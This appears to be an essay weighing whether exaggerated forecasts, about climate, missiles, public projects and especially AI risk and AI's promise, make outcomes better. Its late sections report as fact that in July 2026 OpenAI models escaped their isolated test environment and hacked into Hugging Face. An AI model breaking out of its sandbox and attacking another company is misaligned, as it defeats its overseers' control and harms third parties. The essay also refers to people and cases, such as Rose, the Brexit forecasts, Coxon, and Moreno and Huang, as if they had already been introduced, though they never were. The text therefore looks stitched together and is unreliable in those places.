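Critics who accuse climate scientists of exaggerating often quote a 1989 interview that the climatologist Stephen Schneider gave to *Discover* magazine. Schneider said that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but that they also want to make the world better, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. So, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. He said each scientist has to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

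Critics have often left out that last sentence. With it, Schneider is describing a conflict that scientists face, not recommending that they lie. The full remark is still partly objectionable, because hiding doubts to win support is a form of shading the truth. But it isn't evidence that Schneider or anyone else changed a forecast.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), however, argued in *Climate Change Prediction* that climate scientists are more likely to understate than to exaggerate. For example, satellites measured sea level rising about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had given a best estimate of less than 2. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any rapid future changes in the flow of the ice sheets,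 because scientists couldn't yet estimate them. The IPCC stated the omission, but someone who saw only the range would have thought the danger smaller than the scientists did.

Brysse and colleagues blame scientific habits more than any plan to mislead. Scientists value restraint and tend to distrust dramatic results, so they demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. The pattern doesn't hold for every forecast. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 were consistent with what happened. The number rose to 14 after they adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

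Outside the mainstream assessments, people have made much more alarming forecasts. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck worried that such failures would make people dismiss later warnings, but they didn't measure whether they had. Their list also doesn't show whether anyone exaggerated on purpose, since many of these people may have believed what they predicted. Because the list isn't a representative sample of climate science, it doesn't contradict the finding that scientific panels lean towards caution.

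### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, the agencies had photographs from the first spy satellites and had lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

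Much of this error was probably sincere. Analysts had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they relied heavily on how many it could build. In speeches, politicians easily turned these estimates of capacity into predictions. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, had a motive to give high estimates, and its estimates were higher than those of the Army and Navy. But the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to give low ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and historians disagree about how far he believed in it.

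The clearest deliberate exaggeration came from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, although he knew how few he had. He wanted to deter the United States and gain influence over it. His boasts may have worked for a while, but they also strengthened the Americans who were calling for more weapons.

The United States then built 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning, but he defended the decision as a reasonable response to uncertainty. However, belief in the missile gap can't explain all the spending. President Eisenhower had already begun both programmes, and Kennedy continued to expand them after the satellite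 photographs showed there was no gap. The case is better evidence that an inflated estimate can help justify an arms build-up than that it can cause one.

### Large public projects

People who want a government to build a railway or a bridge have a reason to understate its cost. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

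Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that planners' low estimates were mostly lies. The errors were mainly in one direction, and estimates hadn't improved over 70 years, whereas honest mistakes would fall in both directions and planners would learn from them. Sincere optimism could also produce errors in one direction, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubted that explanation because professional planners had plenty of chances to learn that their estimates were too low.

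The statistics alone can't show whether planners lied, since people often keep underestimating how long a task will take and what it will cost even after experience. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, found more direct evidence when he interviewed officials and consultants who told him that their superiors had pressed them to revise forecasts until a project looked worthwhile. Other researchers, including Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), object that many overruns reflect changes made to a project after the first estimate, such as extra stations, rather than a false estimate of the original plan. The evidence that some planners lie is strong, but nobody knows how much of the 28% is due to lying.

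In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman published a well-known defence of such optimism, the principle of the "hiding hand", based on development projects he had studied. He argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them, and that they would never have started if they had foreseen the difficulties. His main example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that relied on nearby bamboo. The bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened, but the managers found other supplies and the mill survived.

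Hirschman was mainly describing sincere ignorance, but his argument could also excuse a planner who hides the difficulties on purpose. Flyvbjerg (2016) tested this argument on 2,062 projects in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*. If Hirschman was right, unexpectedly large benefits should usually make up for unexpectedly large costs. This happened in only about 22% of projects. In the other 78%, the typical project cost more and delivered less than planned.

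Critics, including Lavagnon Ika (2018), replied that Hirschman never claimed the principle held for most projects. Flyvbjerg's test also doesn't directly measure whether the projects were worth building. Suppose a planner promises that a railway will cost $100 million and bring $150 million in benefits, but it costs $140 million and brings $145 million. The railway fails the test because it cost more and delivered less than promised, but its benefits still exceed its cost by $5 million.

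But that example doesn't justify the planner's lie. A government that weighed costs and benefits correctly would have approved the railway on the honest figures. The lie is useful only if the government would have rejected a worthwhile project, perhaps because most of the benefits would come after the next election. If the government's budget is limited, the lie may also take money from a better project whose planners were honest. Flyvbjerg has argued that this happens often, because the projects that look best on paper tend to be those with the most misleading estimates.

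### How AI differs

In most of these cases, the bias suited the forecaster, but, as with the Brexit forecasts, nobody could prove intent from the figures alone. The most useful evidence came from insiders such as Rose and the planners whom Wachs interviewed. Researchers have measured the harms of biased forecasts better than their benefits, because nobody can observe what would have happened after an honest forecast. Someone who wants to bias an AI forecast therefore can't point to a well-documented success in these fields.

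AI forecasts are harder to check than any of these. Bickel and Kim could expose the bias in the Weather Channel's forecasts because the channel had forecast a 20% chance of rain thousands of times. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could check forecasts against 258 finished projects. There is no comparable record for forecasts of AGI. People have made promises about AI for decades, but most concerned much weaker systems.

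People may also disagree about whether an AI forecast came true. Lim and colleagues point out that this happens even with tornado warnings. Some people call a warning false if the tornado misses their own property, while others count a tornado that changed direction as a near miss. If someone predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2030, and unemployment rises during a recession, economists could argue for years about how much of the rise was due to AI. If governments introduce safety rules and no catastrophe follows, supporters of the rules can say that they worked, and opponents can say that the danger was never real. The missile gap forecasts were easier to check, because analysts could count the launchers in satellite photographs.

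The greatest difference is that the worst outcome would leave nobody to check the forecast. Rode and Fischbeck note that people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails. Imagine ten forecasters who each give a different technology a 10% chance of killing everyone by a certain date. Even if all ten are perfectly calibrated, anyone alive to look back will find that every date passed without a catastrophe, and someone who had put every risk at zero would have a perfect record.

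Survivors therefore can't use the absence of a catastrophe to distinguish an honest forecast of 10% from an exaggerated 30%, or from a 0% that was far too low. If they treat every date that passes without a catastrophe as a false alarm, they will lose trust in honest forecasters as well as in those who exaggerated. They could learn more from warnings of smaller harms, such as cyberattacks or job losses, which happen more than once and leave people able to check the forecasts.

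## Could exaggerating the dangers of AI make it safer?

An AI company that caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm, so an honest warning may give it too little reason to be careful. Governments could force it to pay for safeguards, but politicians have many other problems. Someone who believes AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore say 30%, hoping to alarm voters enough to make politicians act.

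### The case for alarm

Research on public opinion gives this argument some support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that most people favour strong regulation of AI but consider it less important than problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When voters don't care much about an issue, officials and lobbyists tend to decide it, and technology companies have powerful lobbyists. Campaigners may therefore need to make people feel that the danger is urgent, as well as persuade them that it exists.

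Governments also can't wait for proof if the proof would be a catastrophe. And a warning that leads them to prevent one will look wrong afterwards. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had never been real. The repairs did prevent some failures, although countries that spent much less also had few serious problems. But the programmers didn't need to exaggerate to get the repairs made, because they could point to the fault in the code and explain how to fix it.

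Hardly anyone publicly recommends giving a false probability of an AI catastrophe. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended using fear to make people careful, but he wrote in the 1970s about technology in general. Trippenbach and colleagues come closest in the AI debate. They recommend stories that vividly illustrate AI's present harms, "regardless of how common they may be". Their main example is a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and they acknowledge that such stories can make people think these deaths are more common than they are. They hope concern about everyday harms will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

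They don't propose saying anything false, but a campaigner who picks a story because she expects people to overestimate how often such things happen is shading by selective emphasis.

### Honest and exaggerated warnings

Alarm can also make AI more dangerous, for example by convincing governments that they must build it before their rivals do. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if nobody gives a warning, 5% if countries agree to slow down, and 20% if they start a race. The table uses invented figures for how each kind of warning might affect what countries do.

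| | Chance of a slowdown | Chance of a race | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Honest warning | 20% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Exaggerated warning | 30% | 10% | 9.5% |

The exaggerated warning makes a slowdown more likely, and a slowdown is still three times as likely as a race. But it reduces risk no more than the honest warning does, because a race adds twice as much risk as a slowdown removes. If the exaggerated warning raised the chance of a race to 15%, it would be no better than saying nothing.

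Nobody knows the real figures, but anyone defending exaggeration has to compare it with an honest warning as well as with silence. Most of the historical evidence comes from warnings that people seem to have sincerely believed.

### What warnings have achieved

Concern about AI's dangers has attracted money for reducing them. Landau-Taylor (2025) reports that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in 2023 for work on AI governance, and directed about $15 million to smaller AI policy organisations in 2024. The essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, is highly critical of the people who warn about these dangers.

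Warnings have probably influenced governments too. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains that regulators have concentrated on speculative future systems. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government, and to a British taskforce on extreme risks. People who fear a catastrophe would call this emphasis progress. It didn't last in the United States, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

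None of this required an exaggerated number. The best-known warning of 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" without giving a probability.

### Encouraging a race

Landau-Taylor argues that warnings have done more to create dangerous AI than to prevent it. He says campaigners inspired the companies they now fear by spreading the belief that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by an institute concerned with AI's dangers. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leading campaigners in 2013 whether raising awareness might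 speed up the research they opposed, and both said it plausibly could.

This is good evidence that a warning can attract people to build the thing it is about. It is weaker evidence that warnings sped up AI overall, because large technology companies were already investing in machine learning and might have built similar systems soon afterwards. It also doesn't show that exaggeration was to blame. The founders and investors seem to have responded to a claim that campaigners believed, so honest warnings carry this risk too. Exaggeration increases the risk if it makes AI sound more powerful, or closer, than the forecaster thinks it is.

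Landau-Taylor expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. He argues that if campaigners persuade the United States that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will pursue AI research for military purposes rather than stop it.

In a 2018 paper, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an "AI race" is dangerous even if no race is under way, because countries that think they are in one have reason to neglect safety and refuse to cooperate. They were mainly concerned with the claim that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, rather than the claim that AI might kill everyone.

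Claims that superintelligence will arrive soon and claims that it will be hard to control can push governments in opposite directions. A defence minister who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence has no reason to build one first. But suppose a forecaster who thinks superintelligence is ten years away tells him that it will arrive in three and may escape human control. If the minister believes the date but trusts his own engineers to control it, he will conclude that a rival country could have an unbeatable weapon in three years. Exaggerating how soon AI will arrive is therefore more likely to encourage a race than exaggerating how hard it will be to control.

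Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted forecasts of imminent AGI, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that they have already had this effect. He says that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, turned to OpenAI after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the government use the company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that operate without human control. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive in the dispute partly because people who said AGI was near had helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on AI.

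Marcus says only that this is "perhaps" part of the explanation, and his evidence is mainly that the warnings came first. Armed forces also want AI for ordinary reasons. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) argues that apocalyptic and utopian stories make military AI seem inevitable, but it also describes an Obama-era strategy to keep the United States ahead in military technology, and Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in images automatically. Neither depended on a belief in superintelligence. Records of officials citing AGI forecasts as their reason for demanding access to a company's models would be much stronger evidence for Marcus's explanation.

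Landau-Taylor also doubts that a slowdown would help. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so a delay of five or ten years could leave a worse government to deal with AGI. In a discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller accidents before a catastrophe, and that slower development would give people more time to learn from them. Even a declining government with several years to respond to an accident may do better than a competent one with a few weeks.

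### Fatalism and lost benefits

People who conclude that catastrophe is almost certain may see no point in trying to prevent it. O'Sullivan similarly argues that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Exaggerating the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30% is unlikely to make people despair, but exaggerating it to 95% might.

Exaggerated fears can also cause deaths by holding back a useful technology. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a 2026 letter published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, compares campaigns against AI with those against nuclear power. According to the letter, oil companies encouraged excessive fear of nuclear accidents, countries relied more on energy sources that polluted the air, and millions of people died early as a result.

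The comparison shows that too much caution can kill people. But it holds only if campaigners are overstating AI's dangers as badly as people overstated those of nuclear power, which is disputed. No accident at a nuclear power station could have killed everyone, whereas many AI researchers think there is some chance that AI could.

### Accusations of fear marketing

Many critics believe AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit, but they disagree about how. Some suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear for this purpose. Amodei replied that the company had supported a California safety law that exempted smaller developers from its main requirements.

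Other critics think the companies are trying to avoid regulation. A writer in Undark, a science magazine, suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm their products already cause. O'Sullivan argues that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, present themselves as humanity's guardians to justify huge investments and escape democratic oversight. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) counts some of the people who warn of extinction among the industry's biggest champions.

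If critics treat both asking for regulation and resisting it as signs of greed, they can explain anything a company does as greed. The particular rules a company supports are more informative. Support for a rule that burdens it more than its smaller rivals is evidence against regulatory capture. If a company warns of extinction while opposing every rule on present harms, it may be using the warning as a distraction.

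Companies also rarely advertise their own products by frightening people. In the 1880s Thomas Edison campaigned to convince Americans that alternating current was deadly, but he was selling the competing system, direct current. Amodei's warnings apply to Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'. The warnings may still attract investors, because a product that could destroy the world sounds powerful. Marcus calls such warnings "essentially free publicity" for AI companies.

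However, a company can benefit from a warning without exaggerating it. Marcus himself writes that good intentions mostly led to the present situation. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* similarly allows that people may have come to fear extinction in good faith, but argues that others are exploiting them.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

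In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how society should assess extreme risks, criticises the editorial for dismissing the subject.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. The study consisted of three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

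The existential headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings were 0.31 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

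They found no consistent fall in concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significant after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

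These experiments measured opinions after people had read a few headlines. They can't show whether extinction warnings take up legislators' time or divert money from research on present harms, which is closer to O'Sullivan's complaint. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether some participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development. That would be evidence about behaviour, but the main text of their article doesn't give the result.

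### Changing people's estimates

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who had come to Harvard to hear Soares talk about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Kestin and questions from the audience for most of an hour. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if AI companies faced little interference.

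About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the average rose by about 6 percentage points and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
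|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, probably because the others had heard the arguments before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed theirs, so the fall in that group may be due to chance. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

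The share of people who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This increase is weak evidence against the idea that higher estimates make people give up, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone acted on their concern.

Informed audiences may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning read short texts about AI risk, and their beliefs didn't change significantly. Experts may also be less worried to begin with. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

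### Making people willing to act

Studies of what makes people willing to act offer little support for exaggerating the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, got a similar result in March 2026 when it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, held its largest protest yet in London in February 2026, with about 300 people attending.

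People who say in an experiment that they are willing to act may not do so afterwards. Social Change Lab's research funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the possibility that successful messages won't work outside controlled settings.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to anything they have experienced. If so, raising the stated probability from 10% to 30% won't help much, because people aren't ignoring the warning due to a low number.

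A vivid story may persuade people better than exaggeration. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which people found a story about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling. That story was about a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. Campaigners can use such a story honestly if they make clear that the events haven't happened, though it doesn't show how likely they are.

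Campaigners can also make a warning of catastrophe part of a longer argument that starts with more familiar problems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a message-testing firm held with conservatives and liberals in July and August. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious reports that one argument for safety rules appealed to men and women in both groups. It began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and only then turned to future catastrophe. But the reactions of a few people in focus groups don't show what the public will do.

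None of these studies compared an honest probability with an exaggerated one. Their results suggest that campaigners could gain more by talking about more familiar harms than by claiming a higher probability of extinction. They could do this accurately, although they could exaggerate job losses as easily as extinction.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The incident in Engagious's message happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of the company's isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By September, some employees and chief executives of AI companies, including Amodei, were calling for slower development.

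These calls may owe less to years of frightening forecasts than someone who favours alarm might claim. Similar forecasts had been public for a long time, but when a widely publicised open letter in 2023 asked companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months, no leading company did. By 2026, AI systems were far more capable, and one company's models had attacked another company without permission, an incident people could take seriously without trusting anyone's forecast.

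Forecasts probably still affected how people understood the attack. Someone who had heard for years that AI systems might escape human control had a reason to see it as an early sign of something worse, and not just as a security failure. But Amodei and some of Coxon's colleagues seem to have sincerely believed such warnings, so the influence of those warnings is evidence for the value of sincere alarm rather than exaggeration.

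The attack also failed to convince sceptics such as Moreno and Huang. Earlier exaggeration may have made them distrustful, but they may also have had political or commercial reasons to reject any warning.

Defenders of exaggeration would need to find people who called for a slowdown because of a figure the forecaster didn't believe. They would also have to show that an honest figure wouldn't have persuaded the same people after the attack.

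### Have AI forecasters cried wolf?

Marcus worries that false alarms will leave people unprepared when AGI does arrive. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that people are starting to discount warnings because companies keep releasing AI systems without the world ending.

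This doesn't count against the best-known warnings, because they didn't predict that those systems would end the world. The 2023 open letter and the statement on extinction gave no date for a catastrophe. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, has repeatedly refused to predict when AI will become dangerous. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans could arrive within 5 to 20 years, a range that runs until 2043.

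Critics can fairly object that a warning without a date or probability can never be proven wrong. That protects the person who gives it, but it also prevents listeners from learning how much to trust that person.

Some warnings look premature. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity if they were badly misaligned, meaning they pursued the wrong goals. It set the threshold for this class so low that companies had already released models above it without disaster.

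Both were precautions, and neither depended on disaster being likely. If a company delays a model because it sees a 5% chance of serious harm, the delay will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. But someone who remembers only that experts once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release will probably count the warning as a false alarm.

Forecasts that give a date for AGI are easier to judge. In 2025 Marcus wrote that predictions of AGI within two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", partly because models then miscounted letters and broke the rules of chess. Those predictions run to 2027 or 2028, so they haven't failed yet. The weaknesses of 2025 models are also poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

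Much of the charge depends on treating different people as one speaker. "Doomers" can mean Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development indefinitely, or Amodei, who runs a company that develops it. If one person says AGI will arrive by 2027 and another says AGI might kill everyone, a critic can combine the two claims and say "doomers" predicted that everyone would die by 2027.

Landau-Taylor blames "AI Doomers" both for inspiring AI companies and for trying to restrain them, although some of the people he describes did only one of these things. He is more careful about predictions of when AGI will arrive, noting that Yudkowsky has argued against making them, while many of Yudkowsky's followers confidently expect AGI within ten years.

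A forecaster who exaggerates can't count on critics to distinguish her from other forecasters. If she announces that AGI will arrive by 2027 and it doesn't, people may also stop listening to a forecaster who said there was a 10% chance of it arriving by then.

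## Could exaggerating the promise of AI improve outcomes?

Hope can also change what people do about AI. A forecaster who believes AI has a 10% chance of helping to cure a disease within ten years might tell investors and scientists 30%, expecting them to put in the money and effort a cure would need.

### The case for optimism

Many useful technologies need several organisations to invest at the same time. Suppose a chip company, a power company and a hospital group could build a medical AI system together. Each would have to spend $100 million, and would get back $150 million if the other two also invested but nothing otherwise. Each will therefore invest only if it thinks the chance that both others will invest is above two thirds. If a forecaster they all trust puts that chance at 50%, none of them will invest and the system won't be built, but if she puts it at 95%, they all will.

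She doesn't need to exaggerate here, because the hopeful forecast becomes accurate once people believe it, like the forecast that prevents an arms race. But her confidence affects only whether investors fund the system, not whether it works, and if it doesn't work, she has cost them $300 million.

Exaggerating AI's promise could do more good when investors would keep too little of the benefit to justify the cost, as with a cure for a disease. Governments usually solve this problem by funding the research themselves, which doesn't require anyone to believe an exaggerated forecast.

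Pessimism can also deprive useful work of support. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on AI's possible benefits, Amodei says that important discoveries in biology, such as mRNA vaccines, often came years late because other scientists wouldn't support them. In AI, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks couldn't perform certain calculations, and guessed that larger ones would be no better. Many researchers gave up on neural networks for more than a decade, although historians disagree about how much the book was to blame. The guess was wrong, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Someone who had honestly given neural networks a 10% chance of success could have argued for keeping a few laboratories open.

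People may also work harder for a future they can picture. Grba (2025) notes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction has given several generations of engineers their ideas, and that it can make an idea attractive whether or not the idea is sound.

### Hyperstition

Some enthusiasts hold that a hopeful story can create the future it describes. The philosopher Nick Land coined "hyperstition" in the 1990s for an idea that makes itself real. Avanessian and Hennig quote his claim that capitalism is especially sensitive to such ideas, because in economics "confidence acts as an effective tonic". Land's followers treated self-fulfilling prophecies as a technique, although Merton had described them as a social problem.

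The idea reached the AI debate through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts online as Beff Jezos. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* describes it as a response to people who predict doom or want less economic growth. Verdon wanted to spread an "optimism virus", according to The Trusted Insight's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's optimism virus for technological progress* (2024). In Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, part of an interview with Verdon is titled "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the movement's admirers. In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cost lives that AI could have saved.

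Optimists who believe what they say aren't deliberately biasing their forecasts. Hyperstition, the idea that some stories come true because people believe them, is a poor guide to which hopeful stories will work, because people can recognise such a story only after it has come true. Engineers and writers promised flying cars and cheap supersonic travel for decades, and people believed them, but neither became part of ordinary life. If belief does make stories about AI come true, that is as much a reason to avoid telling people that an arms race or a world without jobs is coming as it is to spread hopeful stories.

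### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best example of a forecast that helped itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, reaching about 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He was roughly right. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years because he expected progress to slow.

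The forecast gradually became a plan. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, light sources and chemicals. Different companies make these, and none is much use until the others are ready. From 1992 the American Semiconductor Industry Association organised a roadmap that listed what each part of the industry had to achieve and by when. Chipmakers in other countries later joined. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace.

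None of this required a false forecast. Moore extrapolated from real data and said what he believed. Later roadmaps marked in red the targets nobody yet knew how to reach, which someone trying to inflate confidence would have hidden. Companies could see within a year or two whether they were on schedule. Engineers could see from the roadmap what they would need to do for the forecast to come true, so it was a shared target as well as a prediction.

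However, setting a target couldn't overcome physical limits. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but faster chips produced too much heat, and speeds levelled off at less than half that. The industry stopped publishing the international roadmap in 2016, as chips became harder to shrink and companies' needs diverged.

A false forecast from the same period had a different result. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and the US government repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by almost 2,000, and the rate they found would multiply it by about 8. Companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt when the traffic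 didn't come.

Other companies later bought some of the cable cheaply, so a defender of exaggeration could say the public gained. But companies could have laid the cable as traffic grew, without wiping out so many people's savings and jobs. The claim had briefly been close to true in the mid-1990s, so some people who repeated it probably believed it.

### How promises create obligations

Sociologists have studied what happens after someone makes a hopeful forecast. Harro van Lente described the process in 1993, and he reviewed the research with Mads Borup and two colleagues in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). The paper treats expectations as part of how people build a technology, because expectations attract money and allies and guide what each participant does.

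Suppose a laboratory tells a health ministry that AI could halve the time it takes to diagnose cancer. The ministry funds the project and sets a deadline, so the laboratory must now deliver what it had only said was possible. Other laboratories start similar work to avoid being left out, and hospitals plan to train fewer specialists. If the first laboratory's researchers find the problem harder than they expected, they will risk their grant by saying so, and they may make a bigger promise in the next application to justify the delay. When the results fall short, the ministry may cut funding for the whole field, including laboratories that promised less.

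Borup and colleagues also point out that the people doing the work are often less certain than people further from it. A researcher knows which experiments failed, while an investor sees only the proposal. If the researcher exaggerates her forecast, she widens this gap in certainty.

This research explains why a biased forecast may be hard to withdraw. It doesn't show that exaggerated promises lead to worse outcomes than honest ones, because sincere optimists create the same obligations, and some fields recover quickly from disappointment.

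### Early promises about AI

Herbert Simon was one of the economists who proved that a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. He was also a founder of AI and made some of the field's most famous wrong forecasts. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He seems to have believed these forecasts.

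Optimism helped the field at first. The American military paid for large AI laboratories in the 1960s with few conditions. The British government's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised. Methods that solved small puzzles failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. The council then cut support for AI at most British universities.

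The cuts had several causes besides the broken promises that usually get the blame. The historian Jon Agar argued in 2020 that Lighthill had always thought the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and that the council had steered his report from the start. Researchers at Edinburgh, Britain's main centre for AI, were also quarrelling among themselves. In the United States, a 1969 law required the military to fund only research with a direct military use, which hurt many fields whose researchers had made no such promises. The historian Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there was no general collapse, since the number of people working on AI kept growing through the 1970s.

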